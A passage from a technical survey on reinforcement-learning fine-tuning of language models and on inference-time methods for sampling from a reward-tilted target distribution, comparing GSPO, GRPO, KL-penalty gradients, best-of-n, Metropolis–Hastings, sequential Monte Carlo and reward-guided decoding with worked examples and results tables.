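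Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, found that GSPO made a vision-language model's responses steadily shorter, while GRPO made them longer under the same settings. Both methods average over each response's tokens, which favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. Liu and colleagues argue that these effects roughly balance in GRPO, but that GSPO's clipping removes more wrong answers than correct ones, so the net effect is to shorten responses. Multiplying each response's loss by the response's length removes this bias. It raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, by up to 6.9% over GSPO. Adding harder mathematics problems to the data made responses grow even with GSPO.

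### Training without the ratios

The importance ratio in these algorithms weights the gradient and determines which tokens or responses to clip. Yao and colleagues removed the weight and kept the clipping. On school mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO performed almost identically with and without the weights, while REINFORCE without clipping collapsed.

Yao and colleagues ran the same test on a version of GSPO with Qwen3-30B-A3B, updating the model that generated the samples only once every eight training steps. The learning curves with and without the sequence ratio mostly overlapped. They call this result preliminary, but it is unsurprising because GSPO's clipping range ends less than 0.001 from one. Most of the sequence ratios that affect the update are therefore so close to one that removing them changes little. The GRPO result is more informative because GRPO's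 token ratios can differ from one by 20% before clipping starts.

Both results suggest that GSPO is stable because of what it clips rather than because it corrects better for old samples. They also suggest that the usual clipping range may be too narrow. When Yao and colleagues let token ratios fall by 0.6 or rise by 2.0 before clipping, the version without weights learned faster and stayed stable, except when all the data came from the initial model. Raising GRPO's learning rate didn't produce the same improvement.

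Yao and colleagues explain why REINFORCE can work without importance ratios. They start from an objective with a KL penalty of weight $\tau$ for leaving the current policy $\pi_\theta$. For the policy $\pi$ that maximizes this objective, $R(x,y) - \tau \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y \mid x))$ is the same for every response to a prompt. One gradient step on the squared differences in this quantity between pairs of responses is exactly REINFORCE with the group's mean reward as the baseline. They assume nothing about which policy generated the responses.

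However, it doesn't guarantee a good result from every dataset. Yao and colleagues give an example in which three actions earn 0, 0.8 and 1, and an old policy picks them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The average reward is 0.58. Each action's push is its probability times its reward above that average, which is $0.6 \times 0.22 = 0.132$ for the middle action and only $0.1 \times 0.42 = 0.042$ for the best one, so training on these samples settles on the middle action. Exact ratios would give the true policy gradient and lead to the best action. The correction can matter when samples are old and rarely include the best responses, even if it makes little difference when developers refresh the samples often.

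### Cumulative ratios

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, weight each token by the product of the ratios up to and including it:

$$\rho_t = \prod_{u \le t} w_u$$

*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) had already derived the same correction. It reports that token ratios often work on fresh samples, but with stale samples they can make training unstable or even make it collapse.

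This table shows the weight of each token in two responses from the four-response example, with the reference model as the old policy and the target at $\beta = 1$ as the current one:

| Ratio | "ba", first token | "ba", second token | "bb", first token | "bb", second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token (PPO, GRPO) | 3 | 1.83 | 3 | 0.17 |
| Complete response | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Geometric mean (GSPO) | 2.35 | 2.35 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
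| Cumulative | 3 | 5.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

The proof that cumulative ratios are unbiased assumes that a token's advantage depends only on the text up to that token. The gradient term for position $t$ then doesn't involve later tokens, so only the probability of the text so far needs correcting, and $\rho_t$ corrects it exactly. The ratios of the later tokens average one under the old policy, so including them adds noise without removing bias. In the table, the complete-response ratio after an opening b is 5.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, which averages to the cumulative ratio of 3. Over all four responses, the complete-response ratio has a variance of 2.25, while the first token's cumulative ratio has a variance of 1. When the policies are close and the tokens' ratios are independent with equal variance, the complete ratio has about $T/t$ times the variance of $\rho_t$ for a response of $T$ tokens.

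CTPO, the method Zhang and colleagues tested, doesn't satisfy the proof's assumption. Like GRPO, it gives every token an advantage based on the final reward, which depends on later tokens. The cumulative ratio at the first token doesn't correct for the old policy having written those later tokens. In the example, the average reward after b is 1.20 when the old policy continues and 2.20 when the current policy does, and CTPO's weight for the opening token uses 1.20. With a single reward at the end, only the complete ratio removes all the bias, unless the developer has accurate token-level advantages for the current policy.

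CTPO also widens the clipping limits on $\log \rho_t$ in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$. If the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently, the spread of their sum grows with the square root of the number of tokens, and measurements during training closely followed this pattern. With a fixed range of 0.5 to 5, the algorithm clipped almost no early tokens and up to 20% of late ones. With the widening limits used in the experiments, $\rho_t$ could range from 0.98 to 1.05 at the first token and from about 0.45 to 4.9 at the thousandth, and the algorithm clipped about 5% to 10% of tokens at every position.

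Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models to solve mathematics problems with the help of Python code. The table shows average accuracy on four competitions, with 32 attempts per problem:

| Method | 4 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.2% | 54.6% |
| GSPO | 47.7% | 55.5% |
| CTPO with fixed clipping | not reported | 55.7% |
| CTPO | 51.4% | 58.8% |

With fixed clipping, the cumulative ratio did only slightly better than GSPO at the larger size. Nearly all of CTPO's advantage over GSPO there came from adjusting the clipping to the token's position, which fits Yao and colleagues' view that clipping matters more than weighting. About three quarters of the gain from this adjustment came from one competition, the 2025 AIME, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

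### Two gradients for the KL penalty

Developers also have to choose whether to compute the KL penalty per token or per sequence. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) writes the divergence between complete responses as an expected sum of token-level terms, so both levels give the same value, but their gradients can differ. Changing the policy changes both its next-token probabilities in each context and how often each context comes up. A program that adds up the divergences along a sampled response and differentiates the total misses the second effect because it treats the sampled contexts as fixed.

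Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, write out both gradients. Let $\ell_t = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\big)$ be a token's log-ratio to the reference model. Then the sequence-level gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\sum_{u \ge t} \ell_u\Big) \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

and the token-level gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \ell_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

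The sequence-level KL penalty on a token includes the log-ratios of that token and all later ones, while the token-level penalty includes only the token's own log-ratio. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes the token-level version as a partial gradient of the sequence-level divergence. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) derives a similar exact split between a local term and a term for later tokens, and its penalty omits the second term.

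Deducting the log-ratios from the reward, as in the PPO setup described earlier, gives the sequence-level gradient. Training then aims for the target distribution $\pi^*$. GRPO usually puts the penalty directly in the loss, which gives a local gradient. If the policy can represent any distribution, the token-level version stops changing when

$$\pi(y_t \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s)\, e^{Q^\pi(s, y_t)/\beta}$$

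where $Q^\pi(s, y_t)$ is the average reward when the policy itself finishes the response after that token. It includes no deduction for later divergence.

In the four-response example at $\beta = 1$, both versions write *a* after *b* with probability 0.917. The average reward after *b* is then 2.20, and the remaining divergence from the reference model is 0.41. The sequence-level version subtracts this divergence from the reward to get a soft value of 1.79, and opens with *b* 60% of the time. The token-level version uses 2.20 without subtracting the divergence, and opens with *b* 69% of the time. Its expected reward is higher (1.52 instead of 1.32), but so is its total divergence from the reference model (0.85 instead of 0.63). It scores 0.675 on the sequence-level objective, where the best possible score is 0.693.

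Zhang and Ba nevertheless recommend the token-level version for long reasoning with reliable rewards, where they think penalising each token for everything after it doesn't help. The token-level version is also less noisy. The sequence-level multiplier adds up many sampled log-ratios, so its noise grows with length, as it does with a single reward for a whole response. A developer could reduce this noise without changing the expected gradient by replacing each later log-ratio with the exact divergence in its context, but that takes more memory.

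The paper's main evidence comes from training a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. Averaged over seven datasets, GRPO scored 31.2%, and WARP, an earlier method with a sequence-level penalty, scored 10.6%. GRPO with a token-level penalty scored 34.8% when a moving average of the policy's past parameters replaced the fixed reference model. WARP also uses a moving average, but it differs from GRPO in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The moving reference also changes the training objective, because the policy no longer has to stay close to the original model.

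The estimator for the token-level penalty and the direction of the divergence can also matter a great deal. For each sampled token, GRPO typically uses $v - 1 - \log v$, where $v$ is the reference probability divided by the policy's probability. This estimate averages to the reverse KL divergence, but its gradient averages to that of the forward KL divergence in each context. Zhang and Ba calculated the divergence exactly for the 32 most likely tokens and estimated the rest from one extra sampled token. With the moving reference, this raised the average score from 34.8% to 42.3% for forward KL and to 36.4% for reverse KL. Adding a term that moves probability away from the most likely tokens brought reverse KL to 42.5%. These comparisons are better controlled than the one with WARP.

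### KLPO and regression on log-ratios

KLPO, the method that Zhang builds around token-level advantages, avoids importance ratios by turning training into a regression. It penalises divergence from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that produced the samples, instead of from a fixed reference model. At the level of complete responses, the optimum $\pi^+$ satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^+(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} = R(x,y) - c(x), \qquad c(x) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[e^{R(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

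Training puts the current policy into the left side of the equation and minimises the squared difference between the two sides over the stored samples. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient of the regularised objective, with its sign reversed and the importance ratio removed. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely than before, the regression uses a log-ratio of about 10, whereas importance sampling would use a weight of about 21,000. The regression has no ratio to clip, but errors in the stored probabilities still affect the result. Both approaches have the same optimum if the policy can represent it; otherwise, they can settle on different policies.

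The difficulty with this sequence-level version is estimating $c(x)$, which is $\beta$ times the log of a partition function and differs between prompts. With several responses to a prompt, a developer can estimate it as the average of $R - \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}})$ over those responses. With only one response, the average equals that response's own value, so the difference between the two is zero for every policy and gives no training signal.

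Estimating the partition function directly from one response doesn't help either. If the single sample in the four-response example is "ba", the estimate of $c$ at $\beta = 1$ is $\ln 11$, which is the reward itself, while the correct value is $\ln 2$. The reward and the estimate cancel, so a policy that still equals the old one gets no update. The missing information has to come from other responses to the prompt or from a separate predictor. Collecting several responses takes a lot of compute when each one is a long episode of tool use.

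The token-level version replaces the reward with the token's advantage under the old policy. Advantages average zero in every context, so the best-fitting constant there is $\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)$. A program can compute this from two next-token distributions, without any other responses. The advantages would normally require a value network, but Zhang shows that the final reward is enough. The update follows

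$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[\sum_t \big(R - \beta \log w_t\big)\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \bar g(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $\bar g(s_t)$ is the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over the old policy's possible next tokens. Subtracting it makes the second bracket average zero in every context, so any part of the expected reward that doesn't depend on the token cancels. What remains is the advantage. One complete response therefore gives an unbiased gradient. When the current and old policies are identical, $\log w_t$ and $\bar g$ are both zero and the update is plain REINFORCE.

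Computing $\bar g$ exactly requires the old policy's full next-token distribution at every position. A less demanding option is to draw one or more extra tokens at each position and average over them, which keeps the gradient unbiased. These draws must be independent of the token in the response, because reusing that token would make the second bracket zero. Storing only the most likely tokens needs no extra draws but generally introduces bias.

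The token-level version has a different optimum from the sequence-level one because it uses average values instead of soft values. Because $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the anchor, $\beta$ limits how far the policy moves in each round of training, not its total distance from the original model. Two exact rounds of the sequence-level version at $\beta = 1$ count the reward twice, which gives "ba" a probability of 93%, the same as one round at $\beta = 0.5$. If a batch mixes samples from several old policies, each old policy has its own optimum, and training produces a compromise between these optima.

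Zhang supports KLPO with proofs but reports no training runs in the main text, and lists large-scale evaluation as a next step. The closest experimental evidence comes from Yao and colleagues, who tested a loss developed for the Kimi models that combines REINFORCE with a squared log-ratio for each complete response. The loss worked on school mathematics problems with delayed samples, but the experiments used groups of eight responses per prompt, so they don't test KLPO's main advantage, which is learning from a single response per prompt.

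## Sampling from the target without retraining the model

A developer with a scorer for complete responses can leave the reference model unchanged and use the scorer during generation. The aim is still to sample from the target distribution $\pi^*$, but this requires extra computation for each new response instead of once during training.

### Residual energy-based models

An early version of this idea had nothing to do with preferences. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, wanted more realistic text, so they kept a language model fixed and multiplied its probabilities by a learned correction:

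$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-E(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

This is the target distribution with $-E$ in place of $R/\beta$. $E$ is trained as a classifier that distinguishes real continuations from the model's own, which doesn't require computing $Z$. If both kinds are equally common, the correct odds that a continuation is real are its probability in real text divided by its probability under the model. The classifier's log-odds are $-E$, so if the classifier were perfect, multiplying the model's probability by $e^{-E}$ would give the probability in real text, with $Z = 1$.

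To generate 40 tokens, Deng and colleagues drew 10,000 continuations from the language model, computed the energy $E$ of each, and picked one with probability proportional to $e^{-E}$. This requires generating 400,000 tokens. The table shows results on news articles, with ranges that reflect uncertainty about $Z$. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so lower is better.

| Model | Parameters, millions | Perplexity |
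|---|---|---|
| Base language model | 203 | 17.57 |
| Larger language model | 408 | 15.74 |
| Base model with left-to-right energy | 406 | 15.57–15.58 |
| Base model with bidirectional energy | 328 | 14.61–14.64 |

Most of the corrected model's advantage over the larger language model came from reading the finished text in both directions, which a next-token model can't do. Human raters compared continuations from the larger language model with those from a corrected model whose energy network started from RoBERTa, a pretrained bidirectional network. The corrected model's continuation got more votes on 59.9% of passages. Real text still beat the strongest corrected model on 55.2%.

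These models are tiny by current standards, but whatever the model's size, any method that selects from finished candidates can only return text that the base model wrote.

### Choosing among finished responses

Rejection sampling draws exactly from the target, but it needs an upper bound $B$ on the reward. The developer samples a response from the reference model and accepts it with probability $e^{(R-B)/\beta}$, repeating until one is accepted. In the four-response example at $\beta = 1$, the sampler accepts 2/11 of responses, like the judge in the Bayesian reading, so it needs 5.5 draws on average. The target raises the probability of "ba" by the same factor. A learned reward model rarely has a known bound, and the sampler rejects more responses than necessary if $B$ is too high and no longer samples exactly from the target if $B$ is too low.

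Three other methods use a fixed number of candidates, $n$, and need no bound. Importance resampling, the method that Deng and colleagues used, picks a candidate with probability proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$. Best-of-$n$ returns the candidate with the highest reward. Independent Metropolis–Hastings starts with the first candidate, $y$, and looks at the others one at a time, switching to a new candidate $y'$ with probability

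$$\min\big(1,\ e^{(R(x,y') - R(x,y))/\beta}\big)$$

It always switches to a better response and sometimes to a worse one. For the four-response example, the table gives the probability that each method returns "ba", which has a target probability of 55%:

| Method | 4 candidates | 8 candidates | 16 candidates | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance resampling | 28% | 38% | 46% | 55% |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 30% | 44% | 53% | 55% |
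| Best-of-$n$ | 34% | 57% | 81% | 100% |

With 4, 8 and 16 candidates, Metropolis–Hastings is closer to the target than importance resampling. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) prove in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* that it is at least as close for any number of candidates, by KL divergence in either direction and by many other measures. In three of their five sets of small test problems, Metropolis–Hastings with nine candidates had a lower average divergence than resampling with 51. Both methods make the same model calls for a given number of candidates, so a developer who wants a single response has little reason to use resampling.

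### What best-of-n aims at

Best-of-$n$ passes the target between seven and eight candidates and keeps going, because adding candidates changes the distribution being targeted instead of improving an approximation to the original one. Suppose that rewards have no ties and each response is very unlikely. Let $u$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score below $y$. Any of the $n$ draws could be $y$, and the other $n-1$ must all score lower, so best-of-$n$ multiplies the probability of $y$ by $n u^{n-1}$. This is exactly the target distribution for a different reward, $\log u$, with $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. Since $u$ depends only on how responses rank, the top response gets the same boost whether it is slightly better than the rest or far better.

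The divergence from the reference model is the average logarithm of that factor. Among the chosen responses, $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{best-of-}n} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. With two equally likely responses, the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, but the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. In the four-response example with 64 candidates, the formula gives 3.17 and the true value is 2.29. They also show that the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ if no response has a probability above $\delta$. The formula is therefore accurate for long, open-ended text but can be badly wrong for short answers.

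Because of the logarithm, best-of-$n$ moves away from the reference model slowly as $n$ grows. The bound is 1.84 for 16 candidates and 5.91 for 1,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{best-of-}n})$, by $n - 1 - \log n$, which is already 12.2 for 16 candidates. The method makes low-ranked responses extremely rare long before it makes any response much more likely.

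### Why long responses need earlier selection

Suppose a text consists of 20 independent pairs of tokens, each like the four-response example, and its reward is the sum of the pairs' rewards. Rejection sampling on complete texts would need an average of $5.5^{20}$ draws, or about $6 \times 10^{14}$. For importance resampling and Metropolis–Hastings, Kurennoy and colleagues show that the number of candidates must grow roughly as $e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\text{ref}})}$, which is about 270,000 here. They prove that, in the limit of long texts, no rule for returning one of the candidates can do better, even given both distributions exactly. Best-of-$n$ would need about 740,000 candidates just to match the target's KL divergence from the reference model.

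But a developer who could accept or reject each pair as soon as it was finished would need only 110 pairs on average. Real text doesn't divide into parts that can be judged separately, so efficient methods need another way to evaluate unfinished text.

One option is to reuse parts of a response. QAlign, the method that Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, propose, picks a random position in the current response, keeps the text before it, and lets the reference model rewrite the rest. It accepts the new version $y'$ with probability

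$$\min\left(1,\ e^{(R(x,y') - R(x,y))/\beta}\, \frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right)$$

The reference probabilities cancel because the reference model wrote both endings. The ratio of lengths corrects for the random choice of position. QAlign needs no access to next-token probabilities, so it also works with a model available only through an online service. For a response that stays around 1,000 tokens, 64 steps generate about 32,000 tokens beyond the first draft and need 65 reward scores. Best-of-33 generates about as many tokens but can do so in parallel, while QAlign must finish each step before starting the next. QAlign also has trouble changing an early mistake without rewriting everything after it.

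Faria and Smith report that QAlign's average accuracy over five benchmarks was 57% higher, in relative terms, than the accuracy of a single answer from the same model. QAlign also did better than majority voting with a DPO-trained version of the model, given the same computing budget. Part of the gain comes from voting, because QAlign's final answer on these tasks is usually the most common one among its samples.

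### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo keeps several partial responses and selects among them during generation. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, guide the selection with a twist function, $\psi(s)$. This is a learned estimate of $e^{V(s)/\beta}$, where $V(s)$ is the soft value of the partial response. With $K$ partial responses, the simplest version works like this:

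1. The reference model adds one token to each of the $K$ texts.
2. The twist network scores each longer text.
3. Each text gets the weight $\psi(s, y_t)/\psi(s)$, the factor by which the new token changed its estimated value.
4. The sampler draws $K$ texts in proportion to these weights, with replacement. Promising texts get copied and poor ones disappear.
5. After the last token, the weight uses the actual $e^{R/\beta}$ in place of $\psi$, and the sampler picks one finished response in proportion to the final weights.

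For $K$ texts of $T$ tokens each, this takes $KT$ token steps by the reference model, $K(T-1)$ twist scores and $K$ reward scores. With 16 texts of 1,000 tokens, that is 16,000 token steps, 15,984 twist scores and 16 reward scores. Best-of-16 needs the same number of token steps and reward scores but no twist scores. The model can generate all the texts in one batch, so the user waits only a little longer than for a single response.

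In the four-response example with exact values, about 20 of 100 texts open with b. The weights are 3 after b and 0.5 after a, so about 60 texts open with b after the first selection. Half of these then continue with a. After the final weighting, "ba" has a probability of about 55%, which matches the target.

Inaccurate twists make the sampler less efficient but don't change the distribution it converges to. The estimates cancel along each response, leaving only the true reward from step 5, so a larger $K$ still brings the output closer to $\pi^*$. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues also use the twists to change the next-token probabilities directly, which wastes fewer texts and makes all the weights equal if the twists are exact. The weights also give an unbiased estimate of the partition function, which Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues use to measure how far a sampler is from the target.

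### Scoring a prefix

With a single text and no selection, the method reduces to token-by-token guidance. The sampler uses the earlier formula for the target's next-token probabilities, with estimated soft values in place of exact ones, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It generates the tokens of only one response. The direct way to learn the values is to let the reference model finish many partial responses and fit a network to the resulting $e^{R/\beta}$.

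A method called ARGS skips this training and applies an ordinary reward model to the unfinished text, or prefix. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such scores can be arbitrary. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the rewards of finished responses, so a reward model could score every prefix zero and still minimize the loss. Guidance would then have no effect until the last token. A trained network usually won't be that extreme, because prefixes resemble finished text, but nothing in its training makes its prefix scores reliable.

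To fix this, they also train on prefixes, cutting both responses in a preference pair to the same length and giving each prefix the label of its complete response. With enough data, the difference between two prefix scores becomes the log-odds that the response continuing the first prefix beats the one continuing the second. This is a sensible forecast, but it isn't a soft value, because it reflects the continuations in the dataset instead of the reference model's and averages over preferences instead of exponentiated rewards.

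The table gives average rewards on three tasks, measured by a separate reward model:

| Method | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| Prefix-trained, most likely tokens | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |
| Prefix-trained, random sampling | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |

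ARGS beat unguided sampling on every task, so its prefix scores carry information. ARGS always takes the token with the highest combined score, so the third row is the fair comparison. Prefix training clearly helped on summaries, made no difference on dialogue, and helped on UltraFeedback by not much more than the statistical error.

Best-of-10 did much better on the last two tasks, but it takes ten times as much computation to generate a response. Rashid and colleagues scored ten possible tokens at each step. Scoring added 4.3 times the base model's computation when the scorer was a little under half the base model's size, and 0.47 times when it was about a twentieth of its size.

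### Autoregressive reward models

A reward model can score every possible next token in one pass if it has the form of a language model. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, define the reward as

$$R(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_r$ is a second language model, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on ordinary preference pairs. Guidance then samples in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\, \pi_r(y_t \mid s_t)^{1/\beta}$.

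GPT-4 preferred GenARM's responses to ARGS's on 65% of 300 dialogue prompts and preferred ARGS's on 26%. GenARM was about even with DPO, at 48% to 45%. The comparison with ARGS also reflects different training, because ARGS used an existing reward model. Generating 128 tokens took 7.3 seconds with GenARM, 7.7 with ARGS, and 130.5 with Transfer-Q, which writes a short continuation for each of ten possible tokens before choosing one. In another test, a 7-billion-parameter reward model guided a 70-billion-parameter model and recovered more than 70% of the improvement gained by training the large model with DPO. Xu and colleagues also saw ARGS produce gibberish in longer responses, as we would expect from unreliable prefix scores.

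They prove, correctly, that this form can represent any reward up to a constant for each prompt, but this doesn't mean that token-by-token guidance samples from the target. In the hospital note at $\beta = 0.1$, each opening name has one consistent ending and one inconsistent one, so the matching $\pi_r$ gives both openings a probability of 0.5. Guidance therefore leaves the probability of opening with "Robert" at 40%, although the target requires 55%. The cause is again the local normalisers, which differ between responses.

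Kurennoy and colleagues study the same bias in a decoder that multiplies the next-token probabilities of several trained policies. In their example, the decoder chooses one opening with probability 5/8, but its probability under the target is 1/2. The product of the local normalisers along a response is the weight that Metropolis–Hastings uses to correct the bias, so scoring a candidate takes no extra model call. One additional candidate reduces the opening's probability from 5/8 to 17/32.

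GenARM can serve users with different priorities by combining separate reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, with weights that the user chooses. *PARM* (2025) instead uses a single reward model and mixes parts of its parameters according to those weights. *UniARM* (2026) continues this work towards a unified model.

### Imperfect values and backtracking

Small errors in the values can add up. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reference model generates *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability and the reward forbids *c*, so the correct policy generates *a* and *b* equally often. Suppose the estimate of $e^{V/\beta}$ is 10% too high after every *a*. Guidance then generates *a* 52.4% of the time. That is hard to notice in one token, but over 1,000 tokens it raises the expected number of *a*'s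 from 500 to 524, about one and a half standard deviations. An estimate that is always one token late is worse. It can show that the previous token was a mistake but can't influence the choice of the next one, so guidance has no effect.

Their algorithm, VGB, can extend a partial response by one token or delete its last token. The weight for adding a token is its reference probability times the estimated value of the new text, and the weight for deleting one is the estimated value of the current text. Half the time, VGB does neither, for technical reasons. Overrating a text increases the weight for moving to it from the shorter text, but it increases the weight for deleting its last token by the same factor. Over a long run, the finished responses appear in exactly the target proportions, provided that the final scores are the true rewards.

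If the estimates are always within a fixed factor of the true values, one run of VGB takes about $T^2$ steps for a response of $T$ tokens, up to logarithmic factors. A run may stop on an unfinished response and have to be restarted, which raises the total to about $T^3$, but a small change brings it back to about $T^2$. For 1,000 tokens, even $T^2$ is a million sequential steps, so the method is more plausible for sentences or other large chunks than for single tokens.

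When a small model wrote test cases for Python code, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than token-by-token guidance did, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2. The share of distinct outputs was almost the same, at 37.4% and 37.0%. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits mostly came with extra computation. They also stopped each run at the first finished response, which the theorem doesn't cover.

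Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, ask the same question about sequential Monte Carlo. Their condition limits the Bellman error, the relative gap between a text's estimated value and the average estimate one step later. If this gap is at most about $1/T$ for a text of $T$ steps, the errors compound to a factor of at most about $e$, and the computation required grows only polynomially with $T$. They prove that without a small Bellman error, the worst-case computation is exponential.

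The bound for sequential Monte Carlo grows as $T^2$, compared with $T^3$ for VGB, but is also inversely proportional to the permitted error. Reducing that error from 10% to 1% multiplies this bound by ten and the VGB bound by about two. These are worst-case bounds, so they give little indication of which method is faster on ordinary text.

Errors don't compound in this way if the estimates are exact values for some other reward, because guidance then samples exactly from the target for that reward. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest this is why values learned implicitly, through a policy's own probabilities, have seemed to guide generation better than values fitted by regression. The hospital note shows that an autoregressive reward model's estimates aren't automatically exact values for any reward.

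### When to train the policy instead

The methods differ most in how they handle a target far from the reference model. The last column excludes reward model training.

| Method | Match to the target | Cost for a distant target | Waiting time | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Exact with a valid bound | Largest probability ratio | Unpredictable | None |
| Importance resampling, independent Metropolis–Hastings | Exact in the limit | About $e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}})}$ candidates | One response, if parallel | None |
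| Best-of-$n$ | Aims at a different distribution | Exponential in the divergence | One response, if parallel | None |
| QAlign | Exact in the limit | Depends on how well rewriting explores | Many rewrites in sequence | None |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Exact in the limit | Polynomial in length with accurate values | About one response | Twist network |
| Token-by-token guidance | As good as its values | One response | About one response | Value network or prefix scorer |
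| VGB | Exact in the limit, with true final rewards | Polynomial in length with reasonable values | Many steps in sequence | Value network |

Training the policy takes more computation at the start but much less per response. In the experiment where 30-token texts had to include "amazing", the base model met the condition 0.23% of the time, so rejection sampling needed about 435 draws per accepted text. After Kim and colleagues trained a policy on 800,000 samples, 41.6% of its texts passed, or one in 2.4. Training therefore requires fewer samples in total after about 1,850 accepted texts, without counting the computation for the parameter updates. Asking the model to use the word also raised the acceptance rate, but the texts became less varied and tended to put "amazing" near the beginning.

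Sampling makes more sense for a few difficult prompts, for a reward that changes often, or for a model whose parameters the developer can't change. Training makes more sense when a service answers millions of similar prompts, when users won't wait, and above all when good responses are rare under the reference model.

Training and filtering also work well together. For a rule that texts either satisfy or break, Kim and colleagues prove that the filtered model's divergence from the trained policy equals its divergence from the distribution of the policy's texts that pass the filter, plus the logarithm of the average number of draws needed to get one that passes. Bringing the policy closer to the filtered model therefore limits both the distortion and the number of draws, and the filter still guarantees that every text satisfies the rule.

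## Sharpening whole sequences compared with sharpening each token

The samplers in the previous section need a reward from somewhere, and a learned reward brings its own errors. A model's own log-probability can also serve as the score for a complete response. No learned reward then intervenes, so a comparison of sequence-level and token-level methods tests the difference between the levels more directly. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use this score to define a target for reasoning problems, the power distribution:

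$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)^\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

The reference model here is a base model that has had no reinforcement learning. Raising its response probabilities to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1 sharpens the distribution by shifting probability from unlikely responses to likely ones. At $\alpha = 4$, the usual choice, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

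Developers have long sharpened the distribution of each token by sampling at a low temperature. This method raises each next-token probability to the power $\alpha$, where $1/\alpha$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one before drawing the token. It is generally not equivalent to sharpening the distribution over whole sequences.

### Sums of powers and powers of sums

Both methods can start from the same sum. The model's probability of writing token $y_t$ in context $s$ is proportional to the total probability of all responses that begin with $(s, y_t)$. The power distribution raises each of those responses to the power $\alpha$ and then adds them up:

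$$\pi_\alpha(y_t \mid s) \propto \sum_{y \text{ begins with } (s, y_t)} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^\alpha$$

Low temperature adds them up first:

$$\pi_{\text{low}}(y_t \mid s) \propto \Big(\sum_{y \text{ begins with } (s, y_t)} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big)^\alpha$$

The following example, adapted from Karan and Du, uses $\alpha = 2$:

| Response | Model | Power distribution | Low temperature |
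|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ab | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| ba | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| bb | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

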